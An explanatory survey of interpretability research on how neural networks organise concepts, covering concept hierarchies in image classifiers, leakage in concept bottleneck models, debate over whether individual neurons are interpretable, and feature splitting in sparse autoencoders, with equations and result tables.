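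In VGG-19, which was trained only on narrow labels like "husky", neuron 445 in a late layer contributed most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also to "canine". The probe for "mammal" had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in the late one. So information about this broad class becomes much easier for a probe to detect in later layers, even though "mammal" was not one of the training labels.

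Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the bird probe also responded to car wheels, so dividing "bird" into finer concepts can't fully describe this neuron.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the selected neurons could locate objects. In VGG-16, a probe using the top 10% of neurons for "whole", WordNet's category covering animals, people and plants, located the object correctly in 64.7% of ImageNet images, compared with 52.0% for the best specialized method in the comparison. The neurons carry information about objects, but separating an object from its background doesn't require the finer levels of the hierarchy.

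### Splitting a concept in an earlier layer

Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, let the network's activations determine the concepts. They collect images that the network assigns to one class, such as "parachute", cut out many smaller crops and record a late layer's activations. If $A$ is the table of activations, with one row per crop, they look for two smaller tables without negative numbers that minimize

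$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^{\mathsf T} \rVert_F^2$$

This is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over the whole table. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and $U$ records how strongly each crop expresses each concept. The method resembles an SAE, but uses a short list of concepts for one class. People then look at the crops that express a concept most strongly and decide what the concept is.

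Late layers tend to merge different things that indicate the same class, so a concept may look like a jumble. When it does, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that express the concept most strongly, records their activations in an earlier layer and factorizes again to get sub-concepts. The procedure can be repeated on those sub-concepts.

To rank concepts by importance, the method randomly weakens them and measures how much of the resulting variation in the network's output each one causes. In one example, a network misclassified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, which often appear in photographs of people shovelling.

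### Whether CRAFT's explanations help people

To test the explanations, Fel and colleagues showed people images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then had them guess its predictions for new images. The three tasks were discovering a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learning how a network classifies leaves, and understanding a network's mistakes on two species of fox. The table gives the average percentage of correct guesses over three sessions. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the image regions that mattered to the prediction, and ACE is an earlier method for finding concepts.

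| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

CRAFT helped a lot with the huskies and wolves, where a single bias explained much of the network's behavior. With the leaves, it was only slightly better than heatmaps. With the foxes, people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, and none of the other methods tested helped either. Apparently, an explanation can look clear without helping people predict the network's mistakes.

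Two further experiments, with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people, tested one part of CRAFT, the splitting of concepts into sub-concepts. Participants first looked for the odd one out among five image crops, four of which shared a concept. Experts found it 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for the sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The other participants improved from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043).

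The researchers then showed a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, and asked which group suited it better. About 75% of the answers favored the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence than the first result, despite the more impressive figure, because a narrower group will usually look more like any of its members. Together, the experiments suggest that splitting concepts makes them slightly more coherent, but they don't show that it makes the network easier to predict.

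### Information a concept's name doesn't mention

A bottleneck model's explanation makes sense only if each score measures the concept it is named after. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a simple case where this fails. A model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 3" and "is a 4". Correct yes-or-no answers would identify the threes and fours but would not help classify the other eight digits, half of which are odd. If all digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is 60%.

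But the scores are numbers between 0 and 1. Perhaps a 5 gets 0.03 for "is a 3" and a 0 gets 0.001. The label predictor can learn to use such differences and exceed 60%, though neither concept is present. This is leakage. Formally, a concept leaks information about the label when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $C_i$ is the true value of the concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of it, $Y$ is the label, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

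Leakage seems to be substantial on CUB. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, gave classifiers the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time. A standard bottleneck model trained on those attributes reached 58.2%, and one trained on a single list of attributes per species reached 72.6%. The annotations contain mistakes and omit subtle differences, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the named attributes are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

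Much of the additional information comes from elsewhere in the image. When the researchers computed scores from small patches instead of the whole image, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%.

Even with patches, a score may respond to the wrong part. With one list of attributes per species, the strongest response was near the head in 80% of cases for head attributes, but near the body in only 18% for body attributes. The model often used the head for both, since the head is a good clue to the species. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%. CF-CBM's patches may have the same problem. That would fit with its attributes matching the species' list better than the photograph's own, although errors in the photograph labels could also contribute.

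Saralajew and colleagues tested another kind of bottleneck model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, by blurring the body part that a concept refers to. The predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, but the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores would do little to explain the change to a reader.

Label-free models are also vulnerable to leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test of models retrained with concept labels from the wrong images. LF-CBM leaked strongly because its label predictor could predict the class from small differences in the concept scores. HIL-CBM passes on the same kind of continuous scores, as does CF-CBM, whose binary indicators multiply continuous similarities.

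### Blocking leakage or making use of it

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that turn every score into a yes or no before predicting the label. When Saralajew and colleagues applied this remedy to the standard model's scores, the accuracy they could recover with species-level labels fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. In those labels, each species has a unique combination of attributes, so yes-or-no answers can still identify the species.

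A hierarchy can also reduce leakage by limiting which concepts each decision may use. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) tested this with random, meaningless concepts. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, the hierarchical model gained less accuracy from these concepts than a flat model did. It still reached 75% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so considerable leakage remained.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because a list of concepts is almost always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", for example, a model that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognize reptiles. He proposes letting the model use additional information while keeping it separate from the named concepts, so that people can still correct them. During training, the model also has to predict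 the label well when the correct concept values replace its own.

He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3% accuracy and responded better to corrections than a model designed not to leak, which reached 47.6%. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five activations with the largest weights were the same in both models, so both used the named concepts in similar ways.

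This is a good argument if people want to use and correct the model. It's less reassuring if they want to know what the model has learned, since some of what raises the accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3% doesn't correspond to a named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage would be no better explained and much less accurate.

### Distinctions and hierarchies that people didn't supply

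An explanation can't include a distinction that is missing from the method's vocabulary. HINT cannot describe a neuron that separates two kinds of husky, because its hierarchy stops at the labelled classes. Hybrid-CBM, another bottleneck model, adds concepts that it discovers during training, but people still have to work out what those concepts mean, as they do with CRAFT's. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label, and that people may see in the crops what they expect to see.

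The supplied hierarchy may also differ from the network's own. HINT will rank neurons for any category it's given, so finding neurons for "mammal" doesn't establish that the network groups animals as WordNet does. A useful control would run the method on arbitrary groups of classes and check whether their probes work equally well.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests part of this by checking how often a parent concept is active when its child is, for example "building" when "school" is. LF-CBM, whose concepts have no built-in hierarchy, often activated a child without its parent. A model that places concepts in a curved space suited to tree structures more than doubled the consistency when few concepts could be active. But the hierarchy was built into that model, so the improvement doesn't show whether an ordinary network would organize concepts the same way. CRAFT doesn't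 borrow a hierarchy, but it takes sub-concepts only from crops that already express the parent, so its results will look like a tree whether or not the network is organized like one.

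## Neurons that divide into narrower ones as models grow

Researchers can train the same kind of network at several sizes to look for a hierarchy without specifying one in advance. A small network might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for different kinds of car. Until recently, though, much of the field avoided studying single neurons, largely because of findings from the image classifier InceptionV1.

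### The neuron for cats and cars

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an "ideal" image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the color red or a left-facing curve. InceptionV1 (2014) falls short of this. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports meaningful algorithms in the connections between InceptionV1's neurons, but also that one neuron, 4e:55, responded to both cats and cars. Elsewhere in the network, a feature for cars seemed to spread over a group of neurons for dogs.

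The researchers interpret the second case as superposition. On this view, a network that runs out of neurons stops grouping related things and starts assigning unrelated things to the same neuron, as long as they don't interfere. Many such groupings would work almost equally well, so we can learn almost nothing about how the network represents cats or cars from the fact that they share a neuron.

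Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this reading in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he presents as informal and as a working hypothesis. If the network were storing the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to read the combination back out, and he writes that none does. He also knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

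According to the Chinese news article *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), Cammarata now thinks that 4e:55 detects V-shaped outlines. Fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. The "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera squarely and look the same on both sides.

The earlier mistake came partly from a tool that adjusts an artificial image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the tool tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made the artificial images activate the network more like real photographs do. They also looked at what lowers a neuron's activation most.

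The new label for 4e:55 names a shape instead of an object, so it can cover both the cats and the cars, which no refinement of "cat" could do. One simple test is whether a paper plane activates the neuron more than a round-faced cat does, as it should if the label is right. But "V-shaped" is loose enough to fit many pictures, and it isn't clear that it covers cat legs, which also activate the neuron.

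### One car neuron or several

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers later developed to help deep layers learn. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but he judges 99–100% of those in the retrained network's last layer easily interpretable. His tools have improved too, but the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it, so the architecture must account for some of the difference. The percentage is his own judgment, given in an informal essay, and doesn't measure how well other people could predict the neurons' responses from his descriptions.

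He then trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. The smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one car neuron covering many kinds of car. In the larger networks, several neurons each responded to a specific kind of car.

Each network was trained from scratch, so no individual neuron divided. The claim is that each neuron in a small network corresponds to a group of neurons in a larger one, much as feature splitting relates a small SAE dictionary to a larger one. One could check this directly by taking all the photographs that activate the small network's car neuron and seeing whether each activates at least one car neuron in the large network. If many activated none, the large network would have reorganized the concepts rather than refined them.

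The linear network that learned about living things gives one reason to expect coarser concepts in smaller networks. With only two hidden units, it can transmit only two modes, and training leaves it with the strongest two: what all four items have in common, and the difference between animals and plants. It therefore makes identical predictions for the canary and the salmon, including 0.5 for "can fly". With more hidden units, its predictions for the two can differ. This example can't settle the dispute about superposition, because a linear network has nothing like ReLU to filter out interference and so gains nothing from overlapping directions.

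高 describes a more direct test by Cammarata, who cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were interpretable but broad, rather than jumbled as superposition would predict. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to a variety of round shapes.

However, superposition, in which features have overlapping directions, works best for features that are rarely active together. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the experiment is better evidence about common shapes than about rare objects, for which superposition would be more useful.

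Some studies of older image networks are less favorable to neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into features with more consistent meanings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. By contrast, 高 reports that the SAE features Cammarata measured responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did. These findings are compatible, because an SAE might improve on some neurons and do worse than most.

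### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Even in a network with plenty of capacity, one neuron may respond to things that don't seem to belong together. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. As training continues, a neuron starts to detect offshoots of what it already detects, and these can lead to further offshoots. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected "iy", later "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

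The neuron's triggers form a chain of associations. "Diy" is linked to "iy" by spelling and to "do it yourself" by meaning. The phrase "do it yourself" is not a special case of "iy", so the label "iy" doesn't cover it as a parent feature would cover its child. If a third of the neuron's firings come from the phrase, the label's recall is at most two thirds. A label like "do-it-yourself projects" misses any other "iy" words that still activate the neuron. An accurate description has to list the stages or give the history.

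高 gives a longer example from vision. A neuron that at first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed may come to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only its responses to rapeseed and broccoli might well call it polysemantic.

This account differs from superposition only if the links between the things a neuron responds to are real. With some imagination, people can connect almost any two things in three or four steps, so a plausible chain alone is weak evidence. Copies of the network saved during training provide a better test. If the neuron responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", the proposed history would be wrong. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, an informal observation that other researchers can check.

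If he is right, neurons broaden during training, but larger networks have narrower neurons than smaller ones. The progression from broad to fine therefore appears only when going from smaller networks to larger ones. The change in a single neuron during training looks more like the specific-to-general development that Bayazit and colleagues saw in Pythia.

A history also explains a neuron only if we understand the pattern it started with. Suppose a neuron first responds to a pattern that nobody can name, and later to two offshoots of it. From the history, we can tell that the three are related and in what order they appeared, which is enough to rule out arbitrary packing, but we still don't know what the first pattern is. Working backward from an offshoot we recognize can fail because each link can depend on a different property. Someone who knew only that a neuron responds to "do it yourself"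 would probably look for a pattern related to tools or home repair rather than "iy".

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Earlier work on language models had also discouraged people from studying neurons. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic scored neurons on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Cammarata and his colleagues reached a very different result for Qwen3-32B, a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its neurons sit in parts of the network called MLP layers, and each one computes

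$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations entering the layer, $g$ and $u$ are lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Because the list $w$ is fixed after training but $a$ can be positive or negative, one neuron can have two opposite effects.

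The audit therefore counted each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. It estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as two clean poles. That is reasonable for studying what each pole does, but the share of whole neurons with only one job could be lower than 90%.

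Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and warns that the figures depend on the threshold for weak activations. For example, one neuron fires strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on other voyages or on steam engines. Whether it responds to one topic or several depends on how weak an activation the rater considers and whether steam engines count as a separate topic. For strong activations, in smaller samples that he examined more closely, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures nearer to 97%.

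Part of that difference comes from correcting apparent failures. The auditing tool had listed unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only earlier words. Such corrections are legitimate, but re-examining only the neurons that look messy can raise the figure but not lower it.

### Removing the weak activations

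Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026). This mixture-of-experts model divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. They reported that setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

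The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. A loss of 2 would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall by about 6%. So these neurons have most of their effect when they are strongly active. This makes them easier to study, because a description of only the strong activations can still cover most of a neuron's influence. The strong activations may not have a meaning anyone can state, however.

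To investigate that, the researchers traced which earlier neurons cause each neuron to fire and which later ones use its output, then grouped the firings into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more effect than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Research agents (language models that run experiments) then wrote a description of each neuron. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. The judge also used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, which restored 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Finally, the judge used the descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

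The simulation recovered most of the damage from one neuron, while the earlier attempt to rewrite part of a network in natural language did no better than switching that part off. The simulation had an easier task, because the earlier attempt replaced many features at once and their errors could add up.

### What random text leaves out

The 95% figure is weak evidence that the descriptions capture fine distinctions, for the same reason that the label "dog" did well against random images. One of the paper's examples is a neuron for Colorado. If its description said only "US states", tests on random text would rarely catch the mistake, but tests on passages about Utah and Wyoming would.

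A description can similarly miss a neuron's rare meanings with little effect on its score. The Colorado neuron also occasionally fires on "tornado", a word with the same ending. If "tornado" made up one in a hundred of its firings, a description that left it out would lose only half a percentage point in a balanced test.

The passages written by the judge test fine distinctions better. A judge given only the description "US states" would probably write about the wrong state most of the time, unless it could make many attempts. But a description that is too narrow would still pass. For example, a judge given "skiing in Colorado" would write passages that activate a neuron for Colorado in general. The evaluation lacks a detection test on passages that resemble the ones that activate the neuron. Delisle and Tan's SAE descriptions did much worse on such a test, and neuron descriptions might do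 better or worse than those.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire publications, focuses instead on the choice of prompts. One purpose of interpretability is to explain unexpected harmful behavior, including in situations unlike the training data. Ordinary text may contain few examples of what a neuron does in those situations.

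### What each neuron adds to the output

Other researchers have found support for studying neurons with different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs in order to make verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for, say, "are" over "is" after "The parents". They then kept the top neurons and fixed all the others at their average activations. If $m$ is the strength of the preference, the neurons' faithfulness is

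$$F = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where "full" means the whole model and "none" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. A value of 1 means that the kept neurons reproduce the model's preference completely. About 200 neurons came close to this, roughly as few as the number of SAE features needed.

Earlier comparisons had favored SAEs partly because those comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating effects closed most of the remaining gap. The result shows that a few neurons can control a simple grammatical choice, but not that each of them has a clear meaning.

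In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but its output does one simple thing. Its existing automated description covers when it fires and doesn't mention John. As *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* describes, researchers use several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether its inputs are coherent and whether it has one causal role, and the same unit can pass one test and fail another. The low rate of mixed outputs therefore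 supports Cammarata's view of what neurons do, but it doesn't test his 90% figure.

The same researchers found that changing a fact in a model usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A neuron may therefore be easy to describe but not make exactly the distinction people need.

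### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's 2.9% result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same rise in loss. The table covers the models without experts.

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
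|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As models grow, the share of neurons needed falls but the number needed rises. In Gemma 3, the share drops from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. If larger models just replaced each broad neuron with several narrow ones, and only the relevant one fired, the number needed would stay about the same and the share would fall to around 1%. Evidently the larger models also do much more computation on each token. A small part of the increase may come from the test, because larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise in loss allows less absolute error.

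The study also qualifies the original result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons are counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the model had sent to their expert. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The 90% claim also hasn't been tested yet.

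### Where superposition may remain

Even if a model's neurons were clean, superposition could still occur in its other activations. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models using close to their full capacity.

She mainly argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference for the model to compute reliably. The extra features would probably not be worth the error correction they required. She adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into components found fewer active components in the MLP layers than neurons, whereas we would expect more if those layers used superposition.

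The residual stream has a greater need for compression. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each of the 458,752 neurons in the model's 32 layers adds its own direction to it. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the neurons' directions must overlap. Overlapping directions need not carry different features, since many neurons could add nearly the same direction, as several neurons that promote "John" would. But if even a small fraction of the neurons carry distinct features, the stream holds more features than it has dimensions.

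Both sides could then be partly right. Cammarata's neurons could be understandable individually, but researchers would still need a method for separating overlapping directions, such as an SAE, to identify everything the residual stream contains at a given moment.

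## One model read with dictionaries of increasing size

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features its dictionary will hold, which affects how finely the SAE divides up the activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the model's activations for 8 billion data points.

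In a small dictionary, one feature fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as random-looking strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it. One fired on letters in base64 text, another on digits, and a third on stretches that encode ASCII, the characters of ordinary English text. Similarly, features for particular kinds of mathematics replaced a single feature for mathematical text.

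Feature splitting can provide a hierarchy from broad to fine only if each feature in the larger dictionary has one parent in the smaller one and the splitting reflects the model rather than the SAE. If both conditions hold, a researcher could take a parent from a small dictionary and its children from a larger one, without needing WordNet to supply the hierarchy, as HINT did, or GPT-4, as HIL-CBM did. The method could even find distinctions that few people would think to list, such as encoded ASCII.

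### New features and recombined ones

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature could be broken down further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

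One experiment added individual features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the feature duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. The result depended mostly on the feature's cosine similarity to those in the smaller SAE, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE usually reduced the error.

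By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One of them fired on "make sure". On inputs where it fired, the smallest SAE's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rose, from 2.23 to 2.52, so these inputs are harder in general, but it rose only half as much. Chance differences between training runs explain few of the new features, because 94% of features had a close counterpart when the researchers compared SAEs of the same size.

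Some features in the larger dictionary are new and have no parent in the smaller one, while others have several. Suppose a small dictionary has three features for colors and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". That feature is a child of both "blue" and "square", so the features don't form a tree.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the larger SAEs. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A broad-to-fine description of Einstein would probably start with "scientist" and leave out the first letter of his name.

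Given descriptions of these parts, GPT-4o-mini chose the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the test was easy because the four wrong options were random. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained, so the Einstein feature may contain information that its parts don't capture.

The researchers concluded that no dictionary size is right for every purpose. When they used single features to classify texts, the best size varied across eight data sets. They advise trying several sizes for the task at hand.

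### Why a sparsity penalty merges parent and child

Some of this recombination follows from the SAE's training loss, which penalizes the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose a model represents a labrador as $x = p + c$, where $p$ is the direction for "dog" and $c$ the direction for "labrador". Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. An SAE can rebuild $x$ exactly in two ways:

$$x = 1 \cdot p + 1 \cdot c \qquad \text{(strengths sum to 2)}$$

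$$x = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad \text{(strength about 1.41)}$$

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, but the merged feature gives a lower loss because the straight line to $x$ is shorter than the route along $p$ and then $c$.

Merging "blue" and "square" into one feature brings the same saving but needs a larger dictionary. Ten colors and ten shapes take 20 places as separate features and 100 as merged ones, whereas "dog" and ten breeds of dog take 11 places as separate features and 10 as merged ones. An SAE can therefore merge a parent with its children at any dictionary size, but it needs many spare places to merge independent properties.

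After merging, every breed feature contains the "dog" direction, but no feature fires on all dogs.

### Dorrell's condition

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result about which features can coexist once training has minimized this kind of loss. It studies an ideal SAE that finds the best feature strengths for each input, without the limitations of a one-step encoder.

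A dictionary might have separate features for "dog" and "labrador", each with strength 1 on a labrador. If the labrador direction $c$ tilts slightly toward the dog direction $p$, becoming $c + 0.1p$, the dog feature's strength can drop to 0.9 without changing the reconstruction. The tilted direction is slightly longer than 1, so after rescaling it to length 1, the labrador feature needs a strength of 1.005. The sum of the two strengths falls from 2 to 1.905, and further tilting lowers it more.

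This works because the dog feature is on for every labrador, so its strength can always be reduced. It fails for "blue" and "square". If the SAE tilted "square" toward "blue", a red square would need a blue strength of −0.1, and strengths can't be negative.

For a pair of features, $d$ and $j$, the condition is

$$-\cos\theta_{dj} \in \big[\min r_j,\ \max r_j\big] \ \text{ over inputs where } z_d = 0, \qquad r_j = \frac{z_j}{\mu_j} - 1$$

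Here $\theta_{dj}$ is the angle between the two directions, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\mu_j$ is its average strength, so $r_j$ is −1 when feature $j$ is off. The full condition treats all features together and requires the list of negative cosines between $d$ and every feature to be a weighted average of the lists $(r_1, \dots, r_m)$ for inputs where $d$ is off (that is, to lie in their convex hull).

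Suppose "square" is on for a fifth of inputs, always at strength 1. Its average is 0.2, so $r$ is −1 when it's off and 4 when it's on. If "square" is sometimes on and sometimes off when "blue" is off, the range runs from −1 to 4, which includes every possible cosine, so the condition allows any angle between the two features. But when "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off, and $r$ can only be −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, so the two directions would have to be identical.

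Under this loss, an ideal SAE can't keep a parent and a strict child as separate features. It can keep separate features for categories that never occur together, such as "labrador" and "poodle", which feature splitting produces. It can also keep a "dog" feature that fires only on dogs that don't have their own feature, which is called feature absorption. A missing parent feature is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the broad concept.

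Dorrell checked 3,700 features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations among their 14 million pairs. This agrees with the theory, but a pair passes if it has even one exception. For example, if the labrador feature fired once on something other than a dog, the range would no longer be a single point. The result therefore rules out strict parent-child pairs but not nearly strict ones.

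Violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words fired widely on French text, including every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" fired, so it became that feature's parent. In code, a feature for stray spaces and indentation became the parent of one that fired in nested indentation but had responded to islands and beaches in the original training text. The parent and child relations between features, and even the features' descriptions, can depend on the text used to examine them.

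### Why splitting can continue

The merging argument also implies that the best solution would need only one active feature per input if the dictionary could hold unlimited features. Whenever an input activates two features, adding a feature that points in that input's direction would reduce the penalty.

Inputs can share a feature if they lie on the same ray from the SAE's learned constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. Inputs very close to this constant need no feature. In one of Dorrell's experiments, the data points formed a cross, and the trained SAE used only four of its 30 available features, one for each arm. Language-model activations rarely share rays like this. If all 8 billion data points in the 2023 study lay on different rays, splitting could continue until there were 8 billion features, about 61,000 times as many as in the study's largest dictionary.

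At that extreme, each feature would describe a single data point. Finer features in a larger dictionary may therefore reflect finer concepts, or the SAE may just be using the extra entries to reduce the penalty.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about large dictionaries. They start from the postulate that a model's representation of every input $x$ is a sum of a few atomic features:

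$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Each of the $M$ columns of $A$ is the direction of one atom. The list $z(x)$ gives the atoms' strengths, none of them negative and at most $K$ above zero. The postulate also requires a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that, for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2$$

Two different lists of $K$ strengths differ in at most $2K$ places, so this requirement ensures that they never produce the same activations.

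Their first theorem concerns dictionaries that reproduce the representation exactly, and assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, no dictionary, however large, can use fewer than $K$ features per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must use at least $2K$ of them for some inputs. A dictionary with $M$ features that uses $K$ per input must be the atomic dictionary itself, apart from the order of its features.

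Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space with the single word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need two nouns instead of one, as in "sidewalktree without sidewalk".

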